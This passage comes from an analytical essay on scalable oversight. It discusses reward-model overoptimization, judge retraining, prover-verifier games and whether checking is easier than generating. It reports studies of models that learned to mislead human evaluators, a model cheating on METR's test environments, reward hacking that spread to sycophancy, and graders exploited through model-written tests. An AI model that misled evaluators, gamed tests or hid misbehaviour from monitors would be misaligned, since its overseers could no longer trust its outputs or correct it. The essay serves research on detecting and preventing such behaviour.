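| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged correctness less accurately than a coin toss would. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues used the same method to train policies on actual correctness, the policies became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

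The evaluators' error rates matter most for the classification argument. The same kind of evaluator, with the same time and tools, judged programs with 69% accuracy before the policy's training and 54% after it. Measuring accuracy only on the original policy would have greatly overestimated how well evaluators could judge the trained one. A detector that used the model's internals also did little better than chance on the trained policy, although it was almost perfect at recognizing flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model.

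However, the result has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program cut each passage so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the judge couldn't recognize it, so there was almost nothing left to reward except persuasive writing. The program also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

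Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer policy model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they returned to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

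Their criticism seems right about ordinary training, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. But the flawed setup resembles the case scalable oversight is meant for, where the policy can't reliably do the task and the judge can't tell whether it has. Together, the two experiments suggest that what the policy learns depends heavily on whether it can raise its score by doing the task honestly. When the policy could find the right answer, it learned to do so when trained against the same general kind of judge.

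### When the judge is a set of tests

In much programming work, the judge is an automated test, which isn't affected by persuasive wording but can miss some errors. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

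GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
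|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three rows use the same model outputs and differ only in how the cheating attempts are judged. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which works only for the attempts it catches. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

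METR did not train any model against its tests. The model found their weak points while doing the tasks, which is much closer to active manipulation, something Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

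### Limiting the optimization instead of improving the judge

Developers can retrain the judge on the policy's new outputs, which changes the problem enough to need separate treatment. They can also keep the judge fixed and limit how they use it.

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop early. Under the best-of-n formula this gives up little, because going half the distance to the peak already brings three quarters of the gain. In the invented example, six draws give a gain of 0.74, compared with 1.00 for 147 draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting ever harder on an imperfect judge must lower true quality. It also proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how hard to select, which beat ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation.

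But the judge's score doesn't show where true quality peaks. Someone has to measure true quality, at least on a sample, and that measurement is missing for work that people can't evaluate. A developer could find the peak on easier tasks and assume it lies at the same distance on harder ones. Even stopping at the peak limits the gain to what the judge can support. In the best-of-n formula the highest gain is *a*²/4*b*, which may not be enough to make the policy useful if the judge is poor.

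Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the small judge at a given divergence, but true quality at that divergence was no better. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Nor does a small divergence guarantee a small change in behaviour. Suppose training raises the chance of one harmful output from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the rest of the policy's behaviour in proportion. The divergence is then

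$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

This is less than a tenth of the divergence of best-of-6. A penalty strict enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful learning.

Another option is to train several judges and combine their scores, such as by averaging them or taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a gold judge. Averaging reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. If quality and each judge's error have variance 1, and the judges share half of that error variance, then averaging five judges reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of judges gets it below 0.5. The share of a high score that reflects quality rises from 50% to 63% with five judges, and can't exceed 67% with any number.

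Judges trained on the same weak supervisor's labels are likely to share that supervisor's systematic mistakes, so an ensemble may help least here. Taking the lowest score is safer, but it penalizes any output on which the judges disagree, which may well include an original proof or plan. Running five judges also takes about five times as much compute as running one.

Finally, developers can keep the judge out of training and use it only to filter finished outputs, or as an oracle that people question by hand. This removes the most dangerous form of pressure, since the policy never learns from the verdicts. But filtering still changes the distribution of outputs. A filter that accepts 1.8% of them produces a KL divergence of log(1/0.018), or about 4 nats, which is about as far as best-of-147 sampling moves the distribution. And if an agent revises each rejected output until the filter accepts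 it, the agent is searching for the filter's errors even though nobody is training it.

A filter doesn't improve the policy, so good outputs stay as rare as they were. An oracle avoids even the selection that a filter applies, provided people don't keep rephrasing their question until they like the answer. But people asking questions by hand can't supply the huge number of scores needed to train a policy.

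### Judges trained on weak labels

None of the judges discussed so far was trained on a weak model's labels. Burns et al. and Leike left optimizing a policy against such a judge to later work, and published direct tests are still hard to find.

The nearest experiment is probably one by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained judges on solutions to competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. As in weak-to-strong work, the judges had to generalize beyond their supervision, but their training labels were reliable.

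Using a judge to select among samples worked well. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems when a judge helped to choose among 1,024 solutions. Without a judge, models trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. In programming, using a similar judge to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of correct solutions to 13.0%, from 6.2% with a single program.

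On mathematics, best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-n was overoptimizing against a fairly weak judge. Voting protects against this because an overrated solution can't win alone. But voting requires answers that software can match, such as numbers, and no two research plans or large programs will be the same.

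They also trained policies with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. In some runs, the judge's scores were the only reward for the hard problems:

| Training data for policy and judge | Training method | Hard problems solved before | Hard problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PPO | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | PPO | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | Iterative DPO | 14.9% | 10.7% |

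PPO and DPO are common algorithms for training on rewards or preferences. The drop in the last row looks like overoptimization, especially since the same method raised the figure to 16.0% when it trained only on easy problems. But the test had only about 260 hard problems, so the gains are roughly seven and three problems, and the loss is roughly eleven.

The experiment also hides any decline in quality from further optimization, which is the effect of most interest. For every run, the researchers kept the version of the policy that did best on a validation set with known answers, including answers to hard problems. If quality rose and then fell, this procedure would pick the peak and discard the rest. Burns and colleagues similarly used true labels to choose when to stop training on the preference data. The results show that a judge trained on easy problems can improve a policy on hard ones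 if someone knows when to stop training the policy.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trains a strong policy on a weak model's preferences. It compares a small model before and after alignment training and treats answers as better if the training made them more likely. The strong model first imitates these answers and then learns to prefer them to others. Because the strong model is the policy here, the method doesn't test whether a strong judge trained on weak labels would stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it.

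Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels by drawing them at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Peak quality still grew with the data in much the same way. This result is encouraging for random mistakes, but a weak supervisor's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, which a student can learn to copy.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. A gold judge would define true quality. A weak model trained on the gold judge's comparisons would label new pairs, and a strong model would learn from those labels, as the reward models of Le and colleagues did. Researchers would then optimize the same policy separately against the weak model, the strong model and a ceiling model trained on gold labels, and compare the three peaks in gold score.

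In an invented example, *a* is 1 for all three judges, while *b* is 0.25 for the weak judge, 0.2 for the student and 0.1 for the ceiling model. The quality that a policy can reach, *a*²/(4*b*), then peaks at 1, 1.25 and 2.5 respectively. If the student has closed 80% of the gap in accuracy, it has still closed only 17% of the gap in peak quality. A large student might instead prove harder to exploit than its accuracy suggests, since larger judges withstood more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

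## Whether retraining the judge on the policy's outputs restores the argument

A policy that exploits its judge also produces the examples needed to correct the judge. If the judge overrates padded answers, the policy will produce more of them, and people can label those answers as bad and retrain the judge on them. A defender of the classification argument can therefore blame overoptimization on leaving the judge fixed. Oversight would still be classification, but people would have to keep labeling new outputs.

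The loop has four steps:

1. Train the judge on labelled outputs.
2. Optimize the policy against the judge for a limited number of updates.
3. Draw outputs from the new policy and have the supervisor label them.
4. Add them to the judge's training data, retrain the judge and go back to step 2.

Retraining the judge on the policy's outputs updates the judge's reference distribution as the policy changes. This largely answers the worry that accuracy on old outputs doesn't carry over to new ones. But the process stabilizes only if the supervisor can recognize new errors and label them before they spread, and if the errors eventually run out or become hard for the policy to reach.

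Suppose again that an exploit starts at one in a million outputs and doubles in frequency with each update. After ten updates it makes up about 0.1% of the outputs, so a sample of 500 has a 40% chance of including it. After fifteen updates the sample would contain about sixteen examples, and after twenty nearly every output would use the exploit. A developer who relabels every fifteen updates should therefore catch it in time, but relabelling every twenty-five would be too late to save the policy. Labelling the highest-scoring outputs would catch the exploit sooner.

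It is harder to know whether retraining would eventually remove all the judge's errors. Suppose that after several rounds, the policy would produce each remaining exploit only once in a billion attempts. A training run that draws ten million outputs then has about a 1% chance of sampling any particular exploit, so the policy would probably never learn it. But making exploits rarer helps much less when they come in degrees, as many do. If a little padding scores slightly better and more padding better still, training can reach heavy padding in small steps, even if the original policy would almost never have produced it.

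### People trying to break a classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried the relabelling half of the loop. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training the model on them. In their task, a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more. A classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers had people look for the classifier's errors, but didn't train the language model against the classifier.

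They began with a classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled examples and attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious examples that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to be injurious. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful attacks. In the last round, contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, people labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new classifier. The final training set contained about 18,900 adversarial examples, which replaced ordinary ones to keep the set the same size.

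| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Two misses are too few to show whether the classifier got better or worse on ordinary stories, since the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The search times are more informative. The original classifier wrongly accepted only two of the 100,033 examples in the random test, yet a contractor with the tool could find a new failure in 13 minutes. Doubling that time is a real improvement, but it wouldn't delay a policy that makes millions of attempts by much.

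One result does favour retraining. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, while the examples that fooled the final version fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Retraining seems to have fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The researchers later wrote that their first public account had been too positive and that they had fallen well short of their goal, a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes writing an example in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough for the example to be accepted. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, which would not help against other kinds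 of attack.

The researchers also blamed choices that a later project could change. The contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, the classifier was small, and the researchers updated it only once while collecting the final attacks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the loop in general, but it suggests that a few rounds of relabelling are not enough, even when people can easily recognize the errors.

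### A small verifier and two provers

People are slow at searching for errors, so one can train a model to do it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school math problems whose answers they knew. The "verifier" is the judge, and the "prover" is the policy that writes solutions. They prompted the prover to play one of two roles. The helpful prover was supposed to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the sneaky prover was supposed to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

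Each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers then train the prover against it. If *V′* is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the batch, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

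An output "fits the role" if it comes from the helpful prover and is correct, or comes from the sneaky prover and is wrong. The sneaky prover's successes become training data for the next verifier.

A reward that prioritized being correct (or wrong) over being convincing worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers then drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes. Redwood Research, where Ziegler and colleagues worked, suspected something similar about its contractors' attacks.

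The verifiers did become harder to fool. Three kinds of separately trained attackers generally needed more updates to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 updates against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but two kinds kept succeeding until round 4 against one with a thousandth.

The researchers also had people check solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original prover's. The helpful prover was more accurate than the original, and people could check its solutions about as well. It was less accurate than the prover trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility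 tax. Over the rounds, people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

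In the same paper, Kirchner and colleagues also tested the plain loop. The prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. They then labelled solutions from throughout the run and trained the next verifier on them. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse, and some verifiers became robust enough to prevent a collapse within 8,000 updates. This is probably the best evidence for the defender's reply, since relabelling eventually stopped the prover from learning to exploit the verifier during training. But every label came from a known answer. Kirchner and colleagues say their method requires such answers, and they expect the method to be less relevant where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

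### Updating the judge during training

Other experiments compare a fixed judge directly with an updated one. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics, using a judge that sees the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution. The table gives the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on five mathematics tests.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
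|---|---|
| No training | 38.5 |
| Fixed judge | 24.8 |
| Judge updated at every step | 42.7 |
| Rule-based program that compares answers | 42.2 |

In parallel runs with a Qwen model, the fixed judge's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as the policy's accuracy collapsed, while the updated judge's reward stayed around 0.5.

The fixed judge gave the right verdict on 89.4% of the items in a standard collection of solutions, and the updated judge stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The two would have seemed equally good in a classification experiment, even though one ruined the policy and the other improved it.

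Hong and colleagues updated the judge using the policy's own solutions that the rule-based program had confirmed as correct. They had another model rewrite each solution to reach a wrong answer, then trained the judge to prefer the original. No one had to label the policy's exploits by hand, or even find them. But this method depends on the program, which was right about 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted, though it missed over a third of the correct ones. Using the program directly as the reward worked nearly as well as using the updated judge. For tasks without such a program, it is unclear what would supply the reliable examples.

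Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a setup closer to ordinary preference training. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the judge compared the policy's latest answers for 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, the gold score, which measured true quality, dropped sharply once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances.

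The researchers got the best results when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds and restarted each time from the original policy. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even though the judge had improved. A developer who relabels too late may therefore have to discard both the judge and the policy, including anything useful the policy had learned. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

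Some researchers have recently tried to find exploits without waiting for people to notice them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to attack a fixed reward model, while an auditor learns to recognize the attacks from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If exploits share such signs, people won't have to label every new kind. Reward hacking also carried over between domains. A policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, though it had not been rewarded for sycophancy.

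*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) expresses more doubt about fixing exploits one at a time, because they can appear during training and remain hard to detect. In its experiment, a coding grader accepted a test function written by the model, as long as the function ran without an error. After training, the model exploited this 49.8% of the time. A programmer who knew about the flaw could fix it in minutes, so nearly all the difficulty is in noticing it. The paper's remedy is to restrain how training changes the policy, leaving the grader unchanged.

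### Average quality and single failures

Even when the retraining loop works, it corrects an error only after the policy has made it. How much this matters depends on how much harm one error can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

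His formal version has a system make *T* decisions. The most that any one decision can cost is ρ, and the system makes *k* decisions before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

$$O\big(\rho\, k \sqrt{T}\big)$$

Because this grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is 1, *k* is 1,000 and we ignore the constant hidden in the *O*, the average loss is at most 0.1 over 100 million decisions and 0.01 over 10 billion. Such bounds are proved only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

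The bound says nothing useful if a single decision can destroy most of what people care about, because ρ is then as large as the total value at stake. This is the high-stakes setting, in which Ziegler and colleagues want to avoid even one catastrophic failure during deployment. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts one bad output in 10,000, and that a policy makes 10,000 independent bad attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

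$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Bringing this down to 1% would require a judge that wrongly accepts only about one bad output in a million. The original judge is excellent if an accepted bad output only wastes an hour of someone's time, but it will probably fail if such an output lets an agent copy itself out of the developer's control. The developer may then have no chance to retrain the judge.

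The calculation assumes that people do nothing after a rejection. The judge would catch the first bad attempt 99.99% of the time, and if people then shut the agent down, it wouldn't get another 9,999 attempts. A low false acceptance rate is therefore much more useful when people investigate rejections, but this requires a decision about the policy as well as a verdict on its output. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a policy that knows which outputs the judge accepts may need only one.

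Each setting leaves out a difficulty that the other contains. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can recognize any catastrophe in the training examples, although they may not have time to check every output in deployment. Christiano assumes that errors do little harm but leaves open how to find an objective that measures what people want. He assumes such an objective when he argues that retraining is enough, so his argument doesn't show that labels from a weak supervisor would be enough.

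### Errors the supervisor can't see

In the relabelling experiments described above, the labels came from known answers, a gold judge, or people who could recognize an injury in a short text. With weak supervision, they come from a supervisor whose verdict *w(x, y)* can differ from the correct verdict *v(x, y)*. Retraining on more of these labels brings the judge closer to *w*, which makes it worse wherever *w* and *v* differ.

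Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 10 are good, 980 have bugs that the supervisor can see and 10 have bugs that it can't. At best, retraining teaches the judge to reject all 980, so half of the 20 programs it accepts are bad. Further rounds won't change this, because the supervisor labels the programs with hidden bugs as good each time. If those programs are easier to write than the good ones, or look slightly better to the supervisor, training will favour them.

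In one setting of the human study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers, though the shortened passages may have inflated that figure. A judge trained on those verdicts would learn to accept most wrong answers.

The retrained judge may not end up as bad as its labels, since Burns and colleagues' student models usually outperformed their weak supervisors. But that result depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy, and repeated retraining may make them easier to copy. If the policy keeps producing the same kind of hidden bug, the judge gets thousands of examples of it, all wrongly labelled as good, and such a consistent mistake is about the easiest kind to learn. Restarting from the original policy and keeping the older data might reduce this problem, but Wolf and colleagues tested those choices only with gold labels.

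Low stakes don't remove the problem either. Christiano describes a world in which every large change happens in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people can't understand the pieces, because the situation can get worse without any one decision looking wrong. Retraining would be frequent and easy, but nobody would know which decisions to label as bad.

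A developer may be unable to tell whether retraining has worked. When the supervisor checks a new batch of outputs and finds nothing wrong, the judge may have no serious errors left, or the policy may have moved to errors that the supervisor can't see. The developer can't distinguish these cases by running more rounds with the same supervisor, and needs either true labels for at least some of the outputs or help that lets the supervisor see more of the errors.

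## Whether checking an output is easier than producing it

Relabelling a policy's outputs helps only if the supervisor can recognize the bad ones. Many researchers expect people to manage this even for work they couldn't do themselves, because checking something usually takes less effort than producing it. For example, trying a password takes a second, while guessing it could take years. AI safety researchers often shorten this idea to "verification is easier than generation".

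People use this slogan to support three different claims:

- Checking an output is easy.
- Checking an output is easier than producing it.
- People can check outputs well enough to delegate the work safely.

Checking an output can be easier than producing it and still be hard, as with a proof that takes ten years to find and one year to check. Even when checking is quick, delegation isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to write a program and one hour to check one. A model writes 100 programs, of which 5 are good. The person accepts all 5 good programs and wrongly accepts 5% of the 95 bad ones, which is about 5 more. Checking all 100 takes 100 hours and yields about ten programs that would have taken 200 hours to write, but nearly half of them are bad.

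### What follows from P ≠ NP

Part of the slogan's appeal comes from the widespread belief that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check, so P ≠ NP doesn't tell us how common problems with that property are. Suppose a logical formula has 40 variables. Someone who claims it has a solution can supply one, which takes moments to check. But if someone claims that exactly 3,412,077 of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations are solutions, listing them would prove only that there are at least that many. For long formulas, computer scientists generally don't expect such a count to have a short proof that a program could check quickly.

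Claims that something is absent raise a similar difficulty. One input that crashes a program proves it has a bug, but no single input proves it has none. Co-NP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists expect that for some of these problems, a correct "yes" has no such proof.

Accepting an output requires different evidence from rejecting it. A judge can reject an output after finding one serious flaw, but must conclude that it has none before accepting it. A dataset with equal numbers of accept and reject labels doesn't show this difference.

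Most work that people delegate isn't a formal problem. One participant in the online debate about the slogan gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. Nobody can write down a formula that is true of the right refrigerator and false of the others. Even a purported mathematical proof that one model is best would rest on assumptions about the buyer's values, which the buyer may not understand well enough to check. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in stating the requirement.

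Even for formal problems, the gap between checking an answer and finding one may be smaller than most experts thought. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that no algorithm can solve every instance of 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such an algorithm. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, three specialists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis, will coordinate the checking. Even if the result holds up, P ≠ NP could still be true, because a running time such as 2 to the power √*n* grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than any power of *n*.

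### A program that halts

One alignment researcher proposed a simple case in which producing an output is easier than checking it. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. One line that prints a word is enough. But no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program halts.

The proof begins by assuming that a program H can always correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if H's answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

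Several critics objected that this compares writing one program with judging all programs. A checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls is easy to write, and it would accept the one-line program. It would also reject many programs that halt, but that is acceptable to someone who needs only one.

Another example avoids this objection. A producer asked for a product of two primes can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633. A checker who receives only 8,633 has to factor it. This is feasible for a four-digit number, but nobody knows a quick way to factor the product of two 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. So how hard an output is to check depends on what the producer supplies with it, and checking a proof that an output meets a requirement can be easy even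 when deciding this without the proof is very hard.

One commenter showed more generally that, for a fixed decision problem, checking can't be harder than producing if the proof system can be chosen freely. Suppose the problem is whether a given formula is satisfiable, and the producer has an algorithm that finds a proof whenever the answer is yes and otherwise reports that there is none. The checker can then adopt a proof system in which every proof is a blank page, and check it by running the producer's algorithm and accepting if the algorithm finds a proof.

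The result is correct but gives a supervisor little help. It requires an algorithm that handles every instance of the problem, whereas someone writing a program that halts can choose an easy instance. The checker matches the producer's effort only by repeating the producer's work. A person who delegates a task because they can't do it has no such algorithm to run, and asking the model to run it again would mean trusting the model.

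### Sending unclear work back

The fullest reply to the halting example came from a researcher who is optimistic about delegating work to AI, who compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, while deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments and perhaps a definition of "tall". But a person who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a person who asks for a program that halts can send back any program if they can't tell whether it halts.

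The sceptic who had proposed the example replied that this fails against an adversary. An adversary looks for outputs that will fool the checker, so the output may seem clear and the checker won't think to send it back. The sceptic also questioned the everyday evidence, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review.

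The optimist answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. On this view, delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That seems right when bad work resembles ordinary fraud, where a 20% chance of detection per attempt may deter people or expose them after a few attempts. It is much less reassuring if a single undetected failure could be catastrophic.

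Both agreed that it is very hard to verify that arbitrary software is secure. The optimist attributed this to the fact that an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while the defender has to search everywhere. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 50,000 lines of a million-line program closely. They have a 5% chance of reading the line with a randomly placed flaw, and an attacker who knows which lines they will read can put the flaw elsewhere. But if someone points to the flawed line and explains the attack, the reviewer may need only a few minutes to confirm it. The optimist therefore expects AI systems that search for flaws to make oversight much easier.

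This moves the difficulty from judging the program to finding its flaws. Another commenter imagined a loop in which an AI system names a problem, people fix it, and the system names the next one. People can check each claim, but when the system stops naming problems, they still don't know whether any remain. Fixes can also conflict. For example, it is easy to design a medical test that never misses the disease, by calling everyone ill, or one that never gives a false alarm, by calling everyone healthy, but much harder to design one that avoids both errors.

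The optimist asked for an example of a software vulnerability that people would struggle to recognize even after someone had explained it. The sceptic replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any is only weak evidence that they are rare. The sceptic also cited jury trials, in which one lawyer can point out a flaw in the other's case that the jury can't confirm. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

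The optimist suggested ways to test the question despite this difficulty. Researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. They could also work in fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as computer security, where someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. The optimist had looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

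This is good evidence about software, because an attack either works or doesn't, but weaker evidence about research plans. If a critic says that a plan will fail because it needs an insight nobody has had yet, the supervisor can't check this by running the plan for a few minutes.

### Outputs that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't inspect the outputs of a very capable AI system and determine whether their consequences will be good. He reasons that the system considers options people haven't thought of, and that its outputs act on a world people only partly understand.

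Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI system's plan, the system is much weaker than humans in that field.

He applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, a single intervention large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. If people can't already perform such an act, he argues, it must depend on something the AI system knows and they don't. He concludes that if an AI output would let people save the world, they could not safely check it before using it.

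In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim about verification "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, but supporters of his view have offered examples. They say it is easier to recognize a good physics theory than to come up with one, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. They also say software is easier to check than to write, if the checker can use it, get a clear explanation of it and have its author write good tests.

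These examples don't quite answer Yudkowsky, who is most worried about outputs whose first real test is their use. In most of the examples, people can try the output before they depend on it. People in the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air without understanding how the machine worked, but they couldn't test in the same way whether it slowly leaked something harmful.

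Christiano also argues that safety doesn't have to come from one decisive act. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating risks convincingly. If he is right, people could check each contribution by ordinary means and learn from their mistakes. The disagreement then depends largely on whether the important work can be divided into pieces that people can test separately, and whether those pieces are still safe when combined.

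Even on Christiano's view, easy checking wouldn't make it safe to optimize a policy against a fixed judge. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function developers could train on that people would want an arbitrarily intelligent system to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter along with the system being trained. He also says his central hopes for alignment don't depend on his claim about verification.

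### How large the gap is

Leike gives one of the few numerical estimates in this debate in a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. It is based on OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, for which people both wrote example answers and evaluated the model's answers. Leike reports a gap of about two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute between what these labellers could demonstrate and what they could evaluate. Roughly, they could usefully evaluate a model trained with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as one that wrote as well as they did.

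Leike uses a more cautious figure in his plans. He wants to align models up to about 10,000 times beyond human level, measured in pretraining compute, though he describes that number as a rough educated guess. If simple weak-to-strong training covers a factor of 10 and easier evaluation covers another 10 to 100, scalable oversight has to cover the remaining 10 to 100.

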